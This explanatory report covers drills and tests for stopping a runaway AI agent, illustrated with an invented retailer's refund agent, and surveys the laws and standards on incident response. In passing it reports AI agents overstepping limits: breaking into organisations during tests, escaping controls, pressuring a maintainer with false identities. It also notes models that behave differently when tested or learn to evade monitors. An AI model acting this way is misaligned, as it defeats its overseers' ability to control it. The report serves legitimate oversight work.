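Measurable objectives make reciting harder still. For the third inject, the retailer could require the head of operations to write a notice and get the lawyer to accept it before the inject ends. In their 2024 review, Vykopal and colleagues similarly suggest having trainees carry out simulated actions, such as asking another team for help, while observers check whether they do what the situation requires. This makes the tabletop exercise a little more like a drill, but the participants need only a laptop and the real message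 template.

A related criticism is that designers choose problems with tidy solutions. One paper in the 2024 review argues that tabletop exercises do not reflect uncertain, complex problems, and proposes that participants bring their own unsolved problems. The retailer could ask each participant beforehand which refund failure they would least like to handle, then use one answer without revealing who gave it. The discussion may be hard to score, so it should supplement the scored injects.

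Staff who repeat an exercise can also get better at the exercise without getting better at the job. If the journalist always calls after the agent has stopped, the head of operations will have a statement ready. Surprise injects help, but they make it harder to compare one run with the next. The software that Vykopal and colleagues used in their 2024–2026 exercises can deliver the same scenario repeatedly and record how long each team takes to reach fixed points in it, which helps in comparing different teams. To retest the same team, the retailer could keep the objectives and change the story. For example, the head of operations might be the one on the flight, so the duty manager has to decide what to tell customers. Chambers and colleagues report that Dausey and colleagues likewise recommend designing exercises around problems found in earlier ones, such as unclear roles, instead of around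 scenarios.

An independent evaluator makes it harder for the group to grade itself generously. Evaluation is an underdeveloped part of tabletop exercises. Only three of the 14 papers in the 2024 review dealt with assessing participants or facilitators, and only one proposed a structured method. In it, observers record whether actions are timely, accurate, relevant, complete and cost-effective as participants observe a problem, make sense of it, decide and act. The retailer could use a simpler form with one line for each objective, as long as the warehouse manager fills it in before the debrief, because participants may start to explain away their answers once the debrief begins.

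The evaluator should watch the facilitator too. Another paper in the review is about the mistakes facilitators make, both in doing things they should not and in failing to do things they should. If the facilitator hints that the finance director might be able to approve the restart, the evaluator should record the hint and not count the answer as a pass.

Scoring can discourage people from admitting that they don't know what to do, which is a good reason for the National AI Centre's no-blame rule. The retailer can keep that rule by grading the links instead of the people. It would report that the notification link failed because the specification was ambiguous, without blaming the lawyer or the head of operations.

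Even in a well-scored exercise, participants have advance notice and a quiet room, so the exercise can't show whether the engineer would answer an unexpected page at three in the morning. The retailer has to page her at that hour without warning to find out.

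## Simulating a boundary crossing in a staging environment

After the tabletop exercise, the invented retailer still has three software faults it doesn't know about, and it has calculated its time to stop but never measured it. To look for faults and measure that time, it has to set off the monitor, page a real engineer and have her stop a running agent, which it can do in a staging environment before launch.

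### Preparing the test

Testers start by copying the deployment's full configuration. The retailer's copy needs the same model, system prompt, refund policy, tools and permissions as the version it plans to launch, and the same monitor, alert rule and payment queue. The testers record the version of each, because their result applies only to that combination. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion article about military systems, recommends reporting the configuration, workload and failure conditions with every measured stopping time.

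Next, the testers cut the copy off from real effects. They replace the live payment credential with one that works only in the payment provider's test service, which records refunds without paying them. They replace customers' email addresses with their own. They also block every network connection except those on a short list. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends this default for higher-risk agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. DIGIT reports that the NCSC grades network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the model running locally. A retailer that rents its model over the internet can't reach the strictest level, so it has to keep the list short. Before the run, a tester tries to contact the live payment system from inside the copy and confirms that the attempt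 fails.

The testers keep one connection to the outside world, from the monitor to the on-call engineer's phone, so they can check whether the alert wakes the engineer. Sending the alert to a test mailbox would only show that the software can send it.

The testers then insert the trigger, a batch of artificial refund records totalling $6,000. From this point, the engineer works without help, using her own account and the commands she would use on the live system. One tester acts as controller and can end the run at any time, using a stop that does not depend on the chain under test.

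Finally, the testers check the payment service's records, not just the agent's own status screen, to see whether anything happened after the stop. In an example from Eurasia Review, an operator suspends a military logistics system and sees a confirmation, while a second software agent keeps issuing changes through another service. The testers should keep watching for longer than any delayed instruction could take to arrive.

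### Why testers fake the crossing

Running the agent until it misbehaves is an unreliable way to observe a crossing. If crossings happen at random three times a year, as in the first illustration, a two-week trial has only about an 11% chance of including one. Even then, the testers would not have chosen its time or size, and they might be unable to repeat it. Traditional testing assumes that the same input produces the same result, but VentureBeat's *Intent-based chaos testing is designed for when AI behaves confidently and wrongly* argues that this assumption fails for agents. For example, a complaint that makes the agent overpay once may get a correct answer the next time.

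Research on ordinary software gives another reason to test the response directly. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 failures in five widely used systems that store or process data across many machines. They randomly selected the failures from severe, confirmed reports dated 2010 or later, and reproduced 73 of them. Forty-eight of the 198 were catastrophic, meaning all or most users lost normal access.

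Developers had designed these systems to survive the loss of a component. Yet in 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it incorrectly. Faulty error handling contributed to only 25% of the other failures.

Yuan and colleagues judged that simple tests of the error-handling code could easily have found the fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures. In 35% of the failures, the mistake was trivial. Some of the code only logged the error, some shut down the whole system for too broad a range of errors, and some contained only a note such as "TODO" where the response should have been. One of these notes was in code that ran when a coordinating program restarted, and after a rare restart a user had to log in to each of 4,000 machines to kill leftover processes. In the other 23%, the response was specific to the system but so wrong that running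 that code once would have exposed the problem.

The researchers therefore suggest starting with the error-handling code and working backwards to a test that reaches it. Developers more often feed inputs into the whole system and introduce errors along the way, but such tests are unlikely to produce the rare sequences of events behind the remaining failures. A synthetic trigger likewise lets testers start with the response in a consequence chain, without first finding the strange complaint that sets it off.

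These figures don't show how often error handling fails because, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, errors that the software handled correctly produced no failure reports. The percentages for catastrophic failures also rest on only 48 cases, 21 of them from one system, HBase, and the study covered neither AI agents nor human responders. But the study is good evidence that emergency code can go untested even in mature software, and a company's emergency procedures probably get less testing than its code.

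### The first run: refunds in the queue

The retailer's testers run the first simulation at 3 a.m. on a Tuesday, without telling the engineer the date or time. To represent a busy day, they keep 400 approved refunds of $60 each in the queue, more than the 150 in the earlier calculation, while the agent handles ordinary simulated complaints. The payment service processes 30 refunds a minute.

| Time after the crossing | Event |
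|---|---|
| 1 minute | The monitor raises an alert and the paging tool calls the engineer |
| 5 minutes | The engineer acknowledges the page |
| 11 minutes | She decides to stop the agent |
| 12 minutes | She revokes its payment credential |
| 25 minutes 20 seconds | The payment service records the last refund |

The engineer meets every time limit, and after 12 minutes the agent can't issue any new refunds. But the payment service keeps processing the queue for another 13 minutes and 20 seconds, paying out 400 refunds of $60 each, or $24,000. The last refund comes more than seven minutes after the 18-minute limit, so the run fails and the testers have found F5.

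They would have missed it if they had ended the run when the engineer reported that the agent was off. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* describes the same risk in an invented payment workflow. Stopping an agent may not cancel an instruction it has already sent to another system, and someone watching a quiet dashboard can conclude that the problem is over while connected services are still carrying out earlier instructions.

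To correct F5, the retailer changes the stop command so that it freezes the queue as well as revoking the credential. This creates work for the remedy link, because some of the 400 frozen refunds are for customers with genuine claims. If a member of staff needs one minute to check each refund, checking them all takes six hours and 40 minutes. The retailer should decide before launch who will check them.

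### A run that starts with the agent

The first run skipped the agent's part in causing the crossing, because the testers wrote the refund records themselves. At least one run should therefore start with the agent's own actions, so that the evidence passes through every piece of software between the agent and the monitor.

The testers can cause a crossing with a simple method. *Incident drills and readiness*, a set of engineering notes, describes a drill that places an out-of-date refund policy among the documents a test system searches. The retailer's testers give the staging agent a faulty policy that tells it to approve every request, then send it 30 simulated complaints a minute.

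After ten minutes, the payment service has recorded $18,000 of refunds. The monitor's total is still zero, and nobody has received a page. The controller stops the agent. The testers have found F4, the renamed data field.

The first run missed F4 because the testers had copied the layout of their artificial records from an old document. The records used the field's old name, which the monitor still recognised, so the alert went out. The mistake let the testers reach the queue and find F5, but it also made the monitor appear to work. They should generate future artificial records with the current payment software.

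This kind of run can also reveal actions that nobody thought to imitate, such as an agent offering store vouchers when a refund fails. It can't replace the synthetic trigger, though, because the agent may respond differently each time. With a synthetic trigger, testers can change one link and repeat everything else.

### The fault that staging hides

The retailer corrects the data field and repeats both runs. This time, the alert arrives and the queue freezes. The payment service records no refunds after the engineer's command, and the chain passes within 18 minutes.

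F6 remains because revoking a credential ends open sessions in the provider's test service but not in the live one. If a session lasted 30 minutes after the engineer revoked the credential, the agent could pay out another $54,000. Repeating the staging test would not reveal this, because the test service ends open sessions every time.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns of a similar weakness in systems that check permissions once at start-up and then rely on the stored answer. Testers should list every service they have replaced with an imitation and ask its supplier how the live version differs, especially in how quickly it applies permission changes.

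A staging copy may also hold less data than the live system, handle less traffic or run for only a few hours. Yuan and colleagues found that 38% of failures occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time. But they could have reproduced 98% of the failures on three machines or fewer, and 77% with a small automated test of one part of the software. A small copy can therefore be useful, but only if it includes the conditions that trigger failures.

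The agent may also behave differently in staging, since AI models sometimes change their behaviour when they detect a test. This matters less when testers start with a synthetic trigger, because the model's behaviour doesn't cause the crossing.

### Stopping part of the system

Turning everything off is often the simplest stop to test, but the retailer may prefer something less drastic. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, tries out a hard stop, a spending ceiling, a pause for human approval and a control that interrupts an agent caught in a loop. Each needs its own test, because a working hard stop doesn't show that a pause works. The retailer's version could look like this:

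| Control | What the testers do | Result they need |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-down to five refunds a minute | Send the agent 30 valid requests a minute | The payment service records no more than five in any minute |
| Enforced cap of $20,000 an hour | Request $21,000 of refunds | The payment service refuses the refund that would pass the cap |
| Pause for human approval | Pause the agent halfway through a refund | Order and payment records agree, and no customer gets paid twice when work resumes |
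| Loop breaker | Make one order return the same error repeatedly | The agent stops retrying that order and passes it to a person |

The pause is probably the easiest of these to get wrong. Suppose the agent marks an order as refunded and then sends a request to the payment service to return the money. If the engineer pauses the agent between these two steps, the customer's account shows a refund that never arrives. The testers should choose this moment deliberately, because a pause at a random time would usually miss it. Afterwards, they compare the order records with the payment records and list every refund that appears in only one.

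### Stopping several agents

On a busy day, the retailer might run ten copies of its agent. A monitor that checks each copy separately could miss a crossing, because if every copy pays out $1,500 an hour, none is close to the limit, but together they pay out $15,000. Stopping only the copy that set off an alert could also fail, because the website might send that copy's waiting customers to the other nine, which have the same faulty policy.

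The copies can still be easier to control in groups. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* reports advice from Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert to make an inventory of all agents, divide them into small groups, and give each workload its own identity so that staff can revoke its access separately. Staff can then stop the agents handling electrical goods, for example, without stopping those handling clothes. But if two groups share a credential, revoking it will stop both, so the testers should stop one group and check that the others keep working.

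The most demanding version is the stand-down drill that Homeland Security Newswire recommends. A language model acts through a harness, the software that connects it to files, accounts and tools. Telling the model to stop achieves little if the harness still lets it use those tools. For the retailer, the drill would have four steps:

1. Start all ten copies and give them a shared backlog of simulated complaints.
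2. Order them to stand down while some are in the middle of a refund.
3. Try a harmless request with each credential and confirm that every service refuses it.
4. Check the payment records and the list of running programs for anything that continued.

The third step matters because an agent that has stopped working may still have access. It is also worth including programs that the agents have started, since the Australian Signals Directorate notes that some agents can create others to carry out parts of a task. OpenAI overlooked one running copy of its model after the Hugging Face incident.

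The retailer needs to be able to stop the agent whether or not the model cooperates. The article recommends that organisations withhold access from agents until they are sure the agents will obey an order to stop, but no drill can provide that certainty. The NCSC's advice, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, includes being able to cut an agent's network access and its connection to the infrastructure that runs the model. The drill should test these controls too.

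### When the monitor fails

The testers check the specification's rule about a silent monitor by switching the monitor off and timing how long the page takes to arrive. They should also cut off the monitor's data while leaving it running, because a monitor that repeats an old total every minute isn't silent.

F4 was a third kind of failure, in which the monitor ran normally but calculated the wrong total. A regular test refund would catch this failure. Every ten minutes, the payment software could record a $1 refund to an account the retailer owns, and a separate program could check that the monitor's total includes it. The testers would then break the alert rule on purpose to confirm that the check works.

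The engineer also needs to know what to do with the agent while the monitor is broken. Eurasia Review argues that missing evidence leaves control "unverified", and that the organisation should reduce the system's permissions in proportion to the risk. Hemingway recommends controls that "fail closed", meaning that they block any activity they can't verify as safe. For the refund agent, a limit of five refunds a minute seems a reasonable response to a short monitor failure, since even a completely faulty agent would then lose only $300 a minute. If the monitor is still down after half an hour, the retailer could stop the agent altogether. Under a strict rule, however, an unreliable monitor would repeatedly delay customers whose refunds are correct.

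### Going back to an earlier version

Once the engineer has stopped a faulty update, the retailer may want to roll back to the previous version, but a version that worked last week may not work today. If the payment software has renamed a field since then, the old agent may write records that the new monitor can't read. Knight Capital made its losses worse by trying to go back to its old code.

The testers should practise the rollback while simulated customers are waiting. They restore the model, prompt, refund policy and tool settings together, since nobody may have tried the old prompt with the new policy. If the model comes from a supplier, they also confirm that the supplier still offers the earlier version. They time the whole process, then send ordinary complaints and another synthetic trigger to check that the agent and its monitor work.

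The failures that Yuan and colleagues studied support this caution. More than half could occur only when a service started, and 23% only when a configuration changed. A rollback usually involves both. If it takes several hours, the retailer needs a way to process refunds by hand in the meantime, and staff should practise that too.

### Testing the people on call

Testing on even a perfect copy of the software reveals little about whether someone will answer the phone. An unannounced call-out tests this directly. The paging tool calls an engineer without warning, and she has to acknowledge the page, log in and carry out the first step of the response. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asks in a readiness checklist whether anyone would get a page within the hour on a Saturday.

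The slowest answer is often more informative than the average. Suppose the retailer makes four call-outs and the engineers answer after one, two, two and 11 minutes. The average is four minutes, within the five-minute limit. But during a real fault, the 11-minute answer would have exceeded the limit by six minutes and cost an extra $10,800. Eurasia Review also warns against letting an average hide occasional delays that pass a critical deadline. The retailer should find out why the fourth call took so long, which might be as simple as a phone set to silent.

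An unannounced call-out does not measure judgement very well. Before launch, the engineer knows that the refund agent has no real customers, so she can stop it without worrying about complaints or an angry sales director. The tabletop exercise gave better evidence of judgement. Call-outs also disturb sleep, and too many could teach staff to treat a page at night as another test. A fair compromise is to tell staff which two weeks the tests will fall in, but not which nights.

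Planted test cases measure whether people notice the problems they are supposed to look for. Airports use them to test luggage screeners. Software adds a false image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, and the screener has to report it. The software then reveals that the image was artificial. Over many bags, supervisors can calculate what share of the false images each screener found, and the possibility of a test gives screeners a reason to stay alert.

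The retailer could use this method for the boundary that forbids its agent to pressure customers. A tester mixes 20 invented conversations in which the agent pressures a customer with several hundred ordinary ones. If the reviewers mark 14 of the 20, they have found 70%. The tester also counts how many ordinary conversations they marked, because a reviewer who marks everything would find all 20. The tester can also plant the kettle recall as a case for the on-call engineer, who should investigate the alert and leave the agent running.

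The result may be too optimistic if the planted cases are more obvious or more frequent than real ones. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. The testers should write some subtle cases, spread them over several weeks and replace them regularly so that reviewers don't learn to recognise them. They must also remove the invented conversations from the retailer's statistics afterwards.

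### Planned failures in live systems

Some large internet companies go beyond staging and cause failures in their live systems on purpose. Netflix's Chaos Monkey switches off randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers can respond. Google holds disaster tests that cover staff and procedures as well as machines. In this general approach, called chaos engineering, engineers predict how the system will cope with a failure, cause that failure on a limited scale and compare the result with the prediction.

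VentureBeat argues that AI agents need similar tests, because a system can fail even when every model in it behaves properly. In F5, for example, the agent could approve refunds correctly and the queue could process them in order, but a stop command that reached only the agent or only the queue would still fail.

The main advantage of a live test is that it includes whatever the staging copy leaves out. Live tests have succeeded at Netflix and Google, but those companies have many engineers, and when one of their servers stops, another can usually take over before customers notice. A retailer that deliberately made its live agent overpay might never recover the money, so the success of those companies isn't enough reason for it to copy their approach closely.

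A much smaller live test could still be worthwhile. The retailer could open a session with a spare credential that can pay no more than $1, and only to the retailer's own account. It would then revoke the credential and try to send the $1. If the payment went through, the retailer would have found F6 at almost no cost. It should agree on the test with the payment provider beforehand, so the provider doesn't mistake it for fraud.

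### When the test causes the harm

Several AI incidents in 2026 started in test environments. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The company also said that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. According to the firm Sibenco, incidents involving Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all arose in the evaluation environment of the same outside testing company, Irregular. Developers who hire a specialist therefore still need to check how it isolates the test.

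The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, deliberately connected its cyber evaluation to the internet. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. The institute found that no harm resulted. When it noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that the institute is understood to be introducing tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring.

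Those evaluators wanted to see how capable the agents were, so they allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. A test of the retailer's consequence chain requires neither, because with a synthetic trigger the agent doesn't have to misbehave for testers to find out whether people and software can stop it.

A simulated event can cause trouble if someone mistakes it for a real one. On November 9, 1979, a recorded missile-attack scenario was accidentally sent outside the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, and US air-defence aircraft took off in response. Checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*. The article recommends labels that stay attached to test data as it moves between systems, and test credentials that expire.

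In an unannounced test, an engineer who sees the label "test" on her screen may respond differently. The retailer can leave the label off the first alert she receives but keep it on every record and every message to another department. Without those labels, customer service might apologise to real customers for a fault that never happened, or the artificial refunds might end up in the company's accounts. The controller should also tell the payment provider's emergency desk about the test and agree on a phrase that means a real incident has begun.

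After the run, the testers delete the artificial records, cancel the test credentials and reconnect the monitor to the live payment data. Someone else should check the reconnection, because a monitor still connected to the staging environment would show no refunds on launch day, however much the live agent was paying out.

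## What laws, standards and company policies require to be tested

The retailer in the illustration tested its consequence chain voluntarily. A rule may require a plan, a test of the plan or a demonstrated result. If the rule required only a plan, the retailer could comply by submitting its specification for the refund agent, even with all six faults still in place. If it required a test, the retailer would have to hold an exercise, but might comply even if the exercise went badly. A rule that required a result would be harder to satisfy, because the agent would have to stop within the permitted time.

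Recent AI laws mostly require plans and prompt reporting of serious incidents, while financial regulators and the payment-card industry more often require tests.

### The US practices of October 2026

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published on October 16, 2026, is the official text that deals most directly with AI agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, it stems from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called on NIST to add AI incidents to existing response guidance.

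The ten practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but add that they "may also apply to deployers". CISA describes the practices more narrowly, emphasising unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA. A retailer with a refund agent is therefore at the edge of the intended audience, but can still use the practices.

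The document defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its data is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. An event can qualify even if it harms nobody outside the organisation.

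This definition would cover only some of the ways the refund agent could exceed its limit. If the agent misread a clear refund policy and paid out thousands of dollars, that would probably qualify, because the agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions. If a customer tricked the agent with a hidden instruction, the payments would not qualify, because the agencies would treat them as instructed. Payments made under a faulty policy that the retailer's staff had loaded would probably not qualify either.

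TechRadar's contributor calls the exclusion of attacks a blind spot. He also objects that the document's main audience is limited to organisations that train or evaluate agents, when none of the outside victims he lists was doing either at the time. Both criticisms are fair from a victim's point of view. But the narrow definition is useful because it lets the agencies collect reports about agents that depart from their instructions without mixing in ordinary fraud.

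A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Suppose the refund agent tries to issue store vouchers without permission and the voucher system blocks it. The retailer loses nothing, but it learns that the agent will try to issue vouchers. The agencies recommend setting criteria and severity scores for both incidents and near-misses. They list severity scores as future work, so for now each organisation has to write its own.

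The recommendation is to run "drills and simulations to prepare for SI control incidents", covering detection, response, recovery and reporting. This calls for a test of the plan but doesn't specify how often to run it, which scenarios to use or what counts as a pass. A company could follow it by spending an hour a year discussing a mild incident.

The recommendation on technical controls is firmer about timing. Before deploying their controls, organisations should test and red-team them, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. They may use AI systems as the attackers only where an action outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems.

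The agencies also recommend a channel for outsiders to report an incident. An organisation can easily test its channel by asking someone at another company to report a fictitious incident using only the contact details on the organisation's website. The time the report takes to reach the right person is worth measuring, because for several days in July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face did not realise that they were investigating the same attack.

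### Checks before a restart

The practices come closest to requiring a demonstrated result when an organisation restarts an agent after an incident. According to National Law Review's summary, the organisation should first rebuild the system from verified copies of the model, its harness and its tool settings. It should then patch or report any vulnerability the agent exploited, and confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work.

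To replay an incident, testers feed the recorded sequence of the agent's actions, called its "trajectory", to the strengthened controls and check whether and when the controls react.

For the refund agent, the testers could replay the payment records from a faulty update that paid out $1,800 a minute. The total passes $5,000 during the third minute and the monitor checks it every minute, so the testers can write down beforehand that the alert should arrive before the end of the fourth. Because they are replaying records, they also don't need the agent to repeat its mistake, which it might not do even if it received the same complaints.

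But a replay can't show what the agent would have tried next if a new control had blocked its fourth action. After OpenAI closed the escape routes it knew about in July 2026, its agents found another within two days. The controls might still have passed a replay of the earlier escape. An organisation should also run the live agent against the new controls in an isolated environment, at least when the agent had been actively looking for a way around its controls.

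For incidents during training, the practices also include "training-safe recovery", meaning that the repair should neither reinforce the unwanted behaviour nor make it harder to detect. If developers penalise a model whenever a certain monitor catches it misbehaving, the model may learn to behave well, or it may learn to avoid being caught by that monitor. A replay would not distinguish between these outcomes, because it tests the controls and not what the model has learned.

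The organisation should finish with an after-action report. The Vanguard USA reports that organisations should start or resume training runs, evaluations or deployments only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. This gives those leaders the decision but doesn't set a standard for acceptable risk, so two companies with identical test results could reach opposite decisions and both be following the practices.

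### Whether voluntary guidance will become binding

In the National Law Review article, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green predicts that the practices will probably become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. The lawyer also expects the new definitions to affect contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. This is plausible because courts often consider recognised guidance when deciding whether a company was careless. However, the document states that it is not legal or compliance guidance.

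The same article recommends that lawyers direct incident investigations and after-action reports where appropriate, so that legal privilege can keep them confidential. This may be sensible for a company that expects a lawsuit, but it could also make it harder for customers and regulators to find out whether a promised drill took place or what it revealed.

More detailed guidance may follow. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to set up a community of specialists who could use workshops and tabletop exercises to identify gaps in its guidance. ExecutiveGov reported that participants in NIST's May workshop also saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. A contract may be the quickest way for a small company to make a duty binding. For example, the retailer could require its payment provider to join one drill a year.

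### AI laws

The EU AI Act imposes some of the most detailed duties, but many apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for loans. Systems that pay refunds are not on the high-risk list.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the organisations that supply high-risk systems, to test them before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The tests must also ensure that the system meets the Act's other technical requirements. One of these, Article 14, requires that the people overseeing the system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Read together, the two articles require providers to test whether the stop works.

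"Safe state" is a useful standard even for systems outside the law. A refund agent paused halfway through a refund would not meet it.

The Act's requirements for the people who respond are weaker. Under Article 26, deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, must assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Deployers must also suspend the system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk. The article does not require them to rehearse the suspension. A deployer could probably comply by appointing a trained engineer with the right permissions, without testing whether the engineer can be reached when needed.

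Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must inform the authorities before they alter the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Engineers usually want to repair a fault as soon as they find it, so a drill should check whether they save the evidence first.

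The EU's Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act to postpone its duties for high-risk systems. According to a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, these duties now start on December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

The Act has separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework describing how they manage severe risks. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model. A developer could meet these deadlines without having rehearsed its response.

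California's SB 53 similarly requires large developers of the most capable models to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how they approach "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". Developers must report such incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

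SB 53 doesn't require drills, but it could make a company's promise to run them enforceable. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. If a framework promised a shutdown drill every year, skipping one might be a violation. The risk of a fine also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, for example by writing that it "may conduct exercises as appropriate", which would be very hard to violate.

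New York's RAISE Act follows much of California's approach but sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Illinois SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a company did what it promised, but if the company never promised to rehearse a shutdown, the auditor may have no rehearsal to check. In Congress, a Senate bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA.

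Reporting deadlines can still improve a test because they give the notification step a pass mark. In a simulation, the evaluator can record when staff first knew enough to report an incident and when they had a complete report ready to send. A company that takes four days between those two points has exceeded New York's limit, even if its agent stopped in two minutes.

### Trading, banking and card payments

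Financial firms have used fast automated systems for decades, and some of their rules address the weaknesses the retailer found in its chain.

The EU's 2017 rules on algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, require investment firms to have a "kill functionality". A firm must be able to "cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of its unexecuted orders". This is a duty to achieve a result, and it covers orders the firm has sent but the market has not yet executed. A kill function that left those orders active would have the same fault as the refund agent's queue (F5).

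The rules also require compliance staff to always be able to contact someone with access to the kill function, unless they have access themselves. Firms must generate real-time alerts within five seconds of a relevant event.

Every year, a firm must test whether its trading systems and several of its controls, including the kill function, can withstand heavy activity. The tests include running the systems with twice the highest number of messages the firm handled in the previous six months, and they must not affect the live system. The firm must also test its business continuity arrangements each year and be able to shut down a trading algorithm without causing disorderly trading.

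Testing at double the load would be a good rule for the retailer to adopt. In its first staging run, 400 queued refunds took 13 minutes and 20 seconds to pay out after the engineer revoked the credential, a delay that a test with an empty queue would have missed. With 800 refunds in the queue, the payouts would have taken 26 minutes and 40 seconds.

The regulation has gaps too. It requires cancellation "immediately" without specifying a time limit, so each firm must decide what counts as a pass. The requirement concerns orders to trade, so a firm that cancels them all may still have to deal with losses from trades it has already made.

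The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, payment firms and most other financial companies since January 2025. Article 11 requires them to test their technology response and recovery plans "at least yearly", and after any substantive change to systems that support critical or important functions. They must also test their crisis communication plans. The tests must include cyberattack scenarios and a switch to backup systems, except at the smallest firms.

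Testing after a change matters because an annual test can quickly go out of date. The retailer's monitor stopped working when a software update renamed a data field (F4). If the retailer had held its annual test in January and installed the update in March, the fault could have gone unnoticed until the next test, ten months later.

DORA also requires firms to fix the problems their tests reveal and to check that the fixes work. Regulators select some larger firms to undergo a more demanding exercise at least every three years. Testers imitate real attackers against the firm's live systems without warning its defenders, which tests whether the defenders notice and respond. This exercise is expensive and risky, and would be excessive for most companies that run one AI agent.

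DORA does not apply to a shop, but it may apply to the shop's payment provider, and the retailer could ask what the provider's latest test covered. The retailer might have found F6 by asking whether revoking a credential also ends open sessions.

The rule most likely to bind the retailer is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which a private body sets and card companies enforce through contracts. It covers businesses that handle card data. Under requirement 12.10.2, a business must review its security incident response plan at least once every 12 months and test it, "including all elements" that the standard lists. These include roles and contacts, containment procedures, business recovery and legal reporting duties. The business must also have designated people available at all hours to respond.

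Under the standard's guidance, a tabletop exercise counts as a test, so the retailer could pass with all its technical faults undiscovered. The standard is also about protecting card data, so it doesn't cover an agent that overpays customers without exposing their card numbers. But the retailer already has to bring staff together once a year to test a plan, and adding a runaway refund agent to that exercise would take little extra work.

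The table shows what each source requires for responding to incidents.

| Source | Main audience | Plan, test or result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies' ten practices | Organisations training or evaluating highly capable agents | Plan and drills; working controls before a restart | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Provider tests the system, including the stop; deployer assigns trained people; reports | Law; duties start in 2027 and 2028 |
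| EU code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Plan and reports | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act |
| California SB 53 | Large developers of the most capable models | Published plan and reports | Law |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of the most capable models | Published plan and reports | Law from January 2027 |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Investment firms | Result (immediate cancellation) and yearly tests | Law |
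| DORA | Financial firms | Yearly tests, and tests after major changes | Law |
| PCI DSS | Businesses that handle card data | Yearly test of the plan | Contract |

Some of these differences are justified. A trading firm can count unexecuted orders, but a developer may find it much harder to define when a general-purpose model has exceeded its intended limits. This difficulty affects detection more than the rest of the chain, since using AI doesn't make it harder to rehearse revoking a credential or calling an engineer at night.

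### What AI companies promise

Several AI laws leave the details to safety frameworks that companies write themselves. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, then at the nonprofit SaferAI, examined 12 of these frameworks. They scored each one against 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and governs its decisions, and supported every score with quotations and reasons.

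The criteria use an "if-then" structure that resembles a consequence chain. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own threshold, and if it can't, the company should pause development or deployment. For the refund agent, the risk indicator could be the hourly total of refunds, and the control indicator could be the longest time it took to stop the agent in the last ten drills. A framework with both indicators would commit the company to a result that someone can check.

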